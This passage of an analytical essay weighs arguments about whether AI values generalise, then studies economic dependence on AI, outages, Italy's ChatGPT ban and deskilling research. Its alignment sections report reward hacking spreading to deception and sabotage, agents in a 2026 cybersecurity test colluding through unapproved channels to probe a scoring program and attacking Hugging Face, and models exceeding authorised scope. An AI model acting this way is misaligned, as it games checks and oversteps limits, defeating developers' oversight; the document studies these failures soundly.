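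Supervisors can provide that correction while they are still watching. If the furniture maker notices its agent keeps choosing unreliable brokers, it can retrain the agent, even if the agent would never have changed its priorities on its own. The claim about values is therefore much stronger for a system that runs for years without supervision than for one whose developers check and retrain it. Byrnes also thinks much of the disagreement depends on how much supervision each side assumes.

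Millidge's case rests on a different claim, that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. A reader can often check a proof they could never have found. Reward models, which score another model's outputs during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score. A system that is unsure whether people would like an outcome can also cautiously assume they wouldn't, whereas being cautious about everything would make it bad at most tasks. On this view, a model could learn which outcomes people want well before it can achieve them, so its values would already be in place when its skills grew.

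The claim seems right for outcomes that people can inspect. It is weaker when an outcome is complicated or partly hidden. For example, experts preferred AI-written research proposals until other researchers spent thousands of hours carrying them out. Someone at the furniture maker can easily say that late timber is bad, but may not be able to tell whether a 90-page contract makes late timber likely.

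*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. The paper studies how to train a system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers can't observe. For example, developers might reward a model for correct answers about temperature and rainfall, which they can check, and hope that it will also answer honestly about sunshine, which they have no measurements of. The model might instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are always right during training, both policies receive the maximum reward, but they can give different answers later, when the evaluators can be wrong.

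According to the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This doesn't imply that dishonest agents are likely. Friedl and colleagues prove the theorem for training strategies that don't favour any agent over another that is equally capable, so a developer who could inspect a model's internal workings, or who knew that training favoured honest answers, might avoid the problem.

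The two sides also disagree about whether understanding human values leads a system to act on them. Soares accepts that language models may answer moral questions as well as other questions, but he considers this weak evidence about alignment, because a system can know what people want without being motivated by it. Millidge's argument is mostly about how easy values are to learn, but his conclusion also requires showing that training connects this knowledge to the system's choices. The sphere-following agent could observe its falling score and didn't use it, though it was a far simpler system than a language model.

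Soares also predicts a sudden leap in capability, in which a system masters fields such as physics and biology without specific training for each. His main example is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this comparison, largely because culture gave humans a store of learning that AI training already has. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that a historical development can still be useful evidence when we know the mechanism behind it, since dismissing it for that reason would rule out nearly all historical comparisons.

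The leap is the hardest part of Soares's argument to test. He expects systems to keep improving on alignment tests before it happens, so good results wouldn't be evidence against his argument, which he admits is inconvenient. But goals can fail to carry over without any leap, as they did in CoinRun, so the gradual version of the argument is better supported than the sudden one.

### Two causes of misbehaviour

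According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished in 2018 between benign failures, in which a system stops behaving capably in a new situation, and malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. Another distinction, drawing on ideas from Christiano and Evan Hubinger, concerns how the behaviour came about.

In an evaluation breakdown, the system already behaved badly during training, but the people or programs grading it did not notice and may have rewarded it. In a high-level distribution shift, the system behaved well in training and then encountered a kind of situation that training had not covered. The furniture maker's agent's preference for unreliable suppliers comes from evaluation breakdown if the company's old records marked late deliveries as on time, and from distribution shift if the records were accurate but contained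 no brokers.

More varied training helps with distribution shift, but if the grading is wrong, it only gives the system more opportunities to learn the wrong thing. The Goodfire essay argues that wrong grading is the bigger problem. If graders like flattery, a sincerely kind model might score worse than a flatterer, so training would favour the flatterer even before deployment.

As with premise 1, a failure alone doesn't prove that the situation was unfamiliar. An agent might stay in the same environment and simply become capable enough to find a harmful option. To blame distribution shift, one should name a change in the situation other than the bad behaviour, and preferably show that the behaviour disappears when training includes that change. The shield-collecting agent passes this test, since longer training runs stopped the misbehaviour. Most incidents involving commercial models are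 harder to classify, because outsiders can't examine the training data.

### How good and bad behaviour spreads in language models

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

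Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) studied how something similar could happen in more ordinary training. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive people and attempt sabotage in tests unrelated to the cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour was much rarer.

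The cheating was an evaluation breakdown, since the grading rewarded it. Training had never rewarded sabotage, so the spread from cheating to sabotage came from generalisation. Further safety training with ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in similar chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. That pattern fits distribution shift, since the good behaviour was less reliable in settings unlike those used for the safety training.

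Attempts to make good behaviour carry over to new situations have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI before its later training. The choice of documents affected behaviour in tests close to that material, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar to it. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on the two kinds of documents scored about the same. OpenAI presents these as early results for one model and expects that other versions of the method might do better.

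*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues trained models on artificial documents discussing a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave, before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could come to hold different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. Li and colleagues used the documents to shape what the models learned from the later examples, which may partly explain why they had more success than OpenAI.

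The best evidence for Millidge's side is another study, in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on good conduct to a model's reinforcement learning. The added tasks were set in realistic settings such as health, education and law, and put the model under pressure or gave it conflicting incentives. On more than 80 per cent of the tests outside the training distribution, the resulting model did better than a comparison model given the same amount of training. When the added tasks all concerned health, the model still became less prone to deception and reward hacking on other subjects.

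Alignment can therefore generalise from one subject to another, which is unexpected on a strong reading of Soares's argument. He could reply that he predicts such good results before a leap in capability. The study also compares models on prepared tests, so it offers little evidence about an agent that has spent weeks changing its own situation.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

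This was plainly not a loss of skill. The agents' interest in the scoring program suggests that training had rewarded high scores without sufficiently penalising illegitimate ways of getting them, which would be an evaluation breakdown. But hundreds of agents working together through a channel nobody had approved may also have been a new situation, one they had created themselves. To separate these causes, OpenAI could check whether agents had investigated scoring programs during training and been rewarded for it. It could also give single agents the same test and count how many went beyond it.

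In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in a simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Completing an attack requires both the tendency to attempt one and the skill to finish it, so the difference could reflect the newer model's greater skill rather than worse goals.

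Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests resembled real use closely enough to reveal the problem before release, but that doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. A model might exceed its scope because training rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so, or because its permissions in the tests differed from those it had in training.

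In all three cases, capable agents did things their developers did not want, which supports the part of premise 2 about goals. But these cases can't show that goals fail more often than skills, because an agent that loses its skill far from training will often stop or produce something useless, and few people investigate or report that.

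## What dependence is and what happens when AI is withdrawn

When an AI system loses its skill or pursues the wrong goal, the damage depends partly on what its users can do without it. Their dependence, the subject of premise 3, is what they would lose if the system disappeared now.

Dependence differs from use, trust, reliance and benefit, although all five often occur together. The furniture maker uses its purchasing agent when it has the agent place an order. It trusts the agent if it expects good choices, relies on it if nobody compares the quotes again, and benefits if the workshop runs better. All of this can be true while the company still has its buyers and so hardly depends on the agent. A company whose last buyer has retired may depend on its agent completely, even if it distrusts the agent and checks every order.

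### Benefit, dependence and eroded fallback

Suppose a firm produces 100 units a week before it adopts AI, 130 with AI and 80 just after losing it. The benefit is 130 − 100, or 30, and the dependence is 130 − 80, or 50. The difference of 20 is eroded fallback, the part of its old capacity that the firm no longer has. Experienced staff may have left, or the old list of suppliers may be out of date. If the market has also changed since the firm adopted AI, the right baseline is what the firm would produce today had it never adopted AI.

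Adoption can still be worthwhile when dependence is 50. If the AI is missing for a share *p* of weeks, average output is 130(1 − *p*) + 80*p*, which stays above 100 as long as *p* is below 30/50, or 60 per cent. But this calculation assumes that a week without the AI affects only that week's output, whereas a firm that loses its main customer during the first such week may never recover.

The loss also changes over time. Suppose weekly output is 80 in the first month without AI and rises by 5 each month as the firm hires and retrains people, returning to 100 in the fifth month. By then the firm has restored its fallback, and the only remaining loss is the benefit AI provided. A single figure for dependence therefore needs to be tied to a specific time after withdrawal, such as the first day or the third month.

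Adoption surveys don't measure dependence. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey suggesting that three-quarters of knowledge workers already used language models at work. In each of the four invented firms below, every employee uses AI every day, so all four firms would score the same on an adoption survey.

| Firm | Before AI | With AI | Just after losing it | Benefit | Dependence | Eroded fallback |
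|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its old staff and methods | 100 | 130 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Let them go | 100 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Can switch to a rival's AI within an hour | 100 | 130 | 128 | 30 | 2 | −28 |
| Adopted AI but produces no more than before | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The minus sign means that the third firm's fallback has improved, because it now includes a rival's AI. The fourth firm depends on a tool that has never raised its output. Dependence on a supplier can even fall as adoption rises, since a firm that buys a second AI product may depend less on its first supplier.

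### Alternatives, power and lock-in

The idea that alternatives reduce dependence comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) defined one party's dependence on another as rising in proportion to how much the first wants something the second controls, and falling in proportion to how easily the first can get it elsewhere. The 50 units in the example follow the same logic but measure dependence as a loss.

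In Emerson's theory, a party's power comes from the other's dependence on it. In the example, the AI supplier could charge the firm up to the value of 50 units a week before the firm would be better off leaving immediately. At that price, the firm keeps the value of 80 units, less than it had before it adopted AI. If the firm's fallback had stayed intact, the supplier could have charged no more than 30. The firm can weaken the supplier's position by wanting less of what it supplies or finding other sources, two of the remedies listed in the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*. Getting used to the higher price makes it less painful but doesn't change the imbalance of power.

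Alternatives can also disappear from a whole market. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of new customers prefer product A by 10 points, the other half prefer product B by 10 points, and each customer a product gains makes it 1 point better for later customers. Once A is more than 10 customers ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. If the two types of customer arrive in random order, one product eventually gets that far ahead, but which one depends on chance.

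Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner, and that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse the outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its neighbours use it. Lock-in requires this kind of feedback. If products don't improve as they gain customers, people keep choosing whichever they naturally prefer.

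Arthur's customers choose only once, but an existing customer can be locked in by the cost of moving without being very dependent. Suppose a rival product would be worth 4 units more to a firm, but moving to it would cost 5. The firm stays, but if its supplier closed down, the forced move would leave it only 1 unit worse off. A firm can also be highly dependent without being locked in to an inferior product, if its only possible supplier is excellent.

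### Some hard cases

People who see little reason to worry about dependence usually point to electricity. A workshop that once made 100 chairs by hand might make 1,000 with electric machines but only 5 in a power cut, because nobody there can use the old tools. Its dependence is 995 chairs (1,000 minus 5) and its eroded fallback is 95 (100 minus 5), yet few owners would go back to working by hand. This is a good reason not to treat dependence as harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that dependence is safe. Hospitals still keep generators in case the power fails.

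A claim about how much someone depends on a tool has to specify whether one copy of the tool disappears or every copy does. If an accountant's calculator breaks, she takes another from the drawer and loses nothing. If every calculator in the world stopped working, she might lose most of her output, but that is nearly impossible because each calculator works on its own. When an AI model runs on its maker's computers, however, one fault or decision can cut off all the customers at once.

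The third firm in the table can easily replace its current supplier, so it hardly depends on that supplier, but it could still depend heavily on AI of some kind. Anyone who claims that "companies depend on AI" should therefore say whether they mean a product, a supplier or the whole technology.

The hardest case is a system that nobody is using but everyone plans on having. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to handle calls from patients in an epidemic, and therefore stops keeping a list of reserve nurses. On an ordinary day the system handles no calls, so losing it would not change the hospital's work. The hospital still depends on it, because without it the hospital would have neither the software nor the reserve nurses to handle calls in the next epidemic. "What would be lost" has to include future losses, weighted by how likely they are, or it will leave out backup systems.

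### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Measuring dependence directly requires taking the AI away. This happened in Italy in 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that OpenAI had violated privacy law. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT for users in Italy on 31 March and restored access on 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the ban's effect on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how activity changed in Italy between the last four working days of March before the ban and the first four working days of April, then subtracted the change in Austria, France and Spain. This removes the effect of anything that changed activity equally in all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

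Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in Italian users' overall output. However, users' daily chance of closing an issue (a reported fault or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent in the whole sample. People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these less experienced users down, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

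Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code*, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. During the ban, output of code and new projects in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent, and developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 per cent. Once access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 per cent. Less experienced developers gained the most output from having access, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

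Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. The earlier study offers some support for this, since the boost to less experienced users peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. But the two studies also differed in which comparison countries they used and in what they measured. One recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while the other counted everything they did in a week.

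The 6.4 per cent is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of them used it, the loss among users would have been about 19 per cent. Some Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose suddenly. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code, was also still available. These workarounds make the ban a poor test of how much ChatGPT helps programmers. A study of dependence should include the effect of substitutes such as Copilot, because dependence is what people lose even after turning to alternatives. It should not treat virtual private networks the same way, because they would not help if OpenAI itself had failed.

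ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so developers had little time to lose old skills or dismiss colleagues. The 6.4 per cent is therefore probably lost benefit, with very little eroded fallback. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people who have lost AI with similar people who never adopted it. If the former users did worse, the gap would measure eroded fallback.

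Investors seem to have expected much larger losses for some companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9 per cent of their share value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies. Smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

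A month's lost production can't explain a fall of 9 per cent, because a month's profit is about 0.6 per cent of the value of a company worth 15 times its annual profit. The exposed companies' share prices also showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged investors' confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because of uncertainty about privacy rules. They also found that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, which is closer to a measure of lost work.

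### What happens to trading during an outage

Outages last hours instead of weeks, but there have been many more of them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on the tool. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell roughly 6 per cent below its average, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

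*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines private investors' trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 American stocks, it compares five-minute periods during an outage with the same times on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent during outages, and their number of trades fell by 6.3 per cent. Both falls persisted when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements.

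Price swings also fell by 9 per cent during ChatGPT outages, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly. The paper argues that ChatGPT leads many investors to similar beliefs and makes them overreact together. If this is right, private investors relied on ChatGPT, but losing it temporarily was good for the market.

Other results suggest the opposite. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with ChatGPT's help makes prices better reflect companies' true worth in the long run, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that prices absorb information more slowly during outages. The latter paper's model could reconcile the conflicting findings. In it, as more investors adopt AI, prices first become more accurate because investors are better informed, then less accurate because they make the same mistakes. Whichever view is right, a fall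 in trading during an outage is good evidence that investors rely on AI, but poor evidence that the outage harms them. People who postpone a trade for two hours may lose nothing, and some may have avoided a bad trade.

### Four days without chatbots

In the diary study by Oh and colleagues, ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, gave up language models for four working days. They wrote at least five diary entries a day, then gave an hour-long interview. They postponed some tasks and dropped others. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and another changed her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Several had underestimated how much time the models had been saving them.

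Going without AI also had benefits. Some participants asked colleagues for help and found it better than a chatbot's, and several felt the work was more their own. All participants said that using language models had hindered their skills, although Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption mainly as a sign that working practices had adapted to AI.

Ten paid volunteers can't show how common these reactions are. The study may also have missed the most severe cases, because people who depend most on AI have the best reason to avoid an experiment that removes it. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

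### The outage of 3 September 2026

Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, California time. The times in the table come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, except for the start of the Grok outage, which comes from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The explanation for Claude's outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

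| Company and product | Start (Pacific time) | Reported fixed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6.23 am | 9.16 am | Infrastructure problems |
| xAI (Grok) | 6.30 am | 10.05 am | Outage at a Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | About 7.43 am | 9.15 am | A routing error |

All three therefore had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. Anthropic reported a raised rate of errors and OpenAI said the fault affected some users, so not every user lost service. People also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed any.

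The outages may have had part of their cause in common. SpaceX, which runs the Memphis data centre, apologised to Grok's users and to unnamed "compute partners". ITPro notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. The Memphis failure could therefore have affected Claude too, but neither company has confirmed this. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, whose services many websites run on, reported no major failures at the time. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concludes that nobody has shown that a shared failure caused the three outages.

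Some users of the social network X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because OpenAI's trouble began about 80 minutes after Anthropic's, and a sudden rush could expose a fault in traffic routing. But routing errors can also happen without a surge, and OpenAI has not linked its outage to the others. OpenAI's traffic records could settle the matter by showing whether requests surged before 7.43.

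Reports of the outage contain good evidence that people relied on AI, but almost none that the outage caused losses. For example, Duke University's computing office treated the loss of ChatGPT and Claude as a fault in its own services and posted updates into the afternoon on its status page, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). An analyst told ITPro that such interruptions can cost companies revenue and delay decisions, but nobody appears to have measured how much work stopped that morning.

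### What short outages leave unknown

Scaling up the loss from a two-hour outage can overstate or understate the loss from a long one, because the daily loss is likely to rise at first and fall later. If the furniture maker's agent fails from ten until noon, the orders go out after lunch and the workshop loses nothing. If it fails for two weeks, the timber runs out. If it fails for a year, the company hires buyers and the daily loss shrinks again.

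People also behave differently when they expect a service to return. Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* counted three ChatGPT disruptions in 2026 by mid-May, so regular users have probably learned to wait. One participant in the diary study said she had been putting things off and should start on them now that the study was over, but people can't postpone tasks this way if a product is permanently withdrawn.

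If many companies lost AI for a long time, they would also compete to hire the same people. One furniture maker can hire an experienced buyer within weeks, but a thousand companies that need one in the same month can't all do so. The Italian ban, the longest withdrawal in these studies, lasted only four weeks, early in the technology's use, and workarounds were available throughout. The effect of losing today's more autonomous agents for months is unknown.

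### What a second supplier protects

Many companies plan for outages by using more than one AI supplier. Cheng told Lee that fear of a market shutdown from one tool's failure is "unwarranted because competing tools are available", since large financial institutions typically use several. This seems right for a fault confined to one supplier. A second supplier also strengthens the customer's position when the first raises its prices, as Emerson's theory implies.

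Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a data centre that both of them use, both are down at once for about 44 hours. The second supplier's value therefore depends mostly on what it shares with the first, and customers often can't find that out.

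On 3 September, a company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as a backup would have been covered for about the first 80 minutes of an outage that lasted nearly three hours. After that, both services were failing for some users until just after nine. If the domino suggestion is true, backup plans like this one contributed to ChatGPT's failure, because a supplier that can handle a sudden increase in demand from one customer may be unable to handle it from all of them at once.

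Switching to another model also takes more than a second contract. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* quotes Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research company IDC, who recommends planning for several models. He says a company can keep its own copies of prompts and outputs, but can't simply transfer login details or the state of a conversation to another model. An agent halfway through a long task may have to start again, and someone must find out which orders it has already placed. Staff who know the first model's usual mistakes also have to learn the second's. Having two suppliers doesn't protect a company against an error that both models make or a ban that covers both.

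ITPro recommends preparing other fallbacks, such as running with fewer functions or temporarily returning to manual work, and testing them in advance. Manual work is the only one of these that would still work if the company lost every AI supplier. The furniture maker could test it by switching off its agent for a day each quarter and having its staff place the orders. If they can't, the company will find out during a planned test, when the agent can still place the orders.

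## How reliance on AI affects human skill and checking

When the furniture maker switches off its agent for a day, some staff may find that they have forgotten how to place orders, and newer staff may never have learned. Both are forms of deskilling, and both make a company less able to work without AI, even if no staff leave. Reliance on AI can also lead people to check less, even when they still have the skill. For example, a buyer who could still spot an unreliable broker may have stopped reading the quotes.

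The chance that a person catches an AI system's mistake is the share of outputs they check, multiplied by their chance of spotting a mistake when they check. A buyer who checks half the system's orders and spots 80 per cent of the mistakes in them catches 40 per cent of all mistakes. If she checks only a tenth of the orders with the same skill, she catches 8 per cent. If she still checks half but her skill declines and she spots only 40 per cent of the mistakes in them, she catches 20 per cent. If both happen, she catches 4 per cent.

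### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice that operators no longer get. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost this skill. When the machine fails, something is usually wrong with the process too, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

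Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no such time. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

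Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

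A system that learns from examples tends to leave people the cases furthest from its training. Suppose each of the furniture maker's buyers used to handle 3,000 orders a year, 30 of them unusual. If the agent takes all the ordinary orders, each buyer still gets the 30 unusual ones but no longer handles the 2,970 from which she learned what a normal quote looks like. If the agent improves and passes on only a tenth of the unusual orders, she gets three a year.

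A learned system may also fail to hand the hard cases to a person, because it often can't tell that they are unfamiliar. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. The purchasing agent could hide a problem this way by ordering extra timber whenever a broker delivered late.

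Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies of people and machines, so it doesn't show how quickly AI users lose their skills. A person may also be familiar with a case that is rare in a machine's training. For example, a buyer who once worked for a timber merchant may know a lot about brokers.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. People may follow the machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called this kind of excessive reliance "misuse".

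*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had also missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking them against other instruments. It gives an error rate of about 55 per cent when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. The article doesn't name the studies, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, even among pilots.

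Automation bias can occur on the first day someone uses a system, and it ends when the system is switched off. Deskilling takes longer to develop and persists, at least for a while, after the system is removed. Researchers therefore have to test people without the AI to measure deskilling.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known test of this kind in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

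The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

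The doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each one. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

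Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. She adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how many adenomas they found.

In the trials that Zhou cites, AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. But the doctors in Poland did no better with AI than they had before it was introduced. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used it, compared with 28.4 per cent before. Deskilling may have cancelled out the benefit of the software. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

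It would be surprising if doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience lost a skill in three months while still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the drop would reflect reduced attention more than lost ability.

A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) 5 millimetres or larger, so the Polish and Norwegian percentages in the table measure different things.

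| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After they lost it, their rate was not significantly different from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients. But some of the doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and trainees improve over time anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

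For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the Polish estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after the AI is removed. A hospital would resemble the Polish centres in the first hours of an outage, and would come to resemble the Norwegian clinics if it lost its software permanently.

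Other evidence is thin. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline, although they could have improved over that time for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied mathematics classes in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 secondary-school students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice sessions, one group could use GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another could use GPT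 Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and similar resources.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a version of the same paper, reports that GPT Base raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm. Anyone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped students learn.

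Bastani and colleagues think the students used GPT Base as a crutch. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most of them simply asked for the answer, and that GPT Base's answers were correct only 51 per cent of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from students copying the model's mistakes, and a better model would make fewer. But a student who copies correct answers still gets no practice at finding them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between students who used older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

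The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the year's curriculum, so the experiment can't show what happens to students who use AI for everything. It also measured learning in teenagers, and adults who have already mastered a subject may be affected differently.

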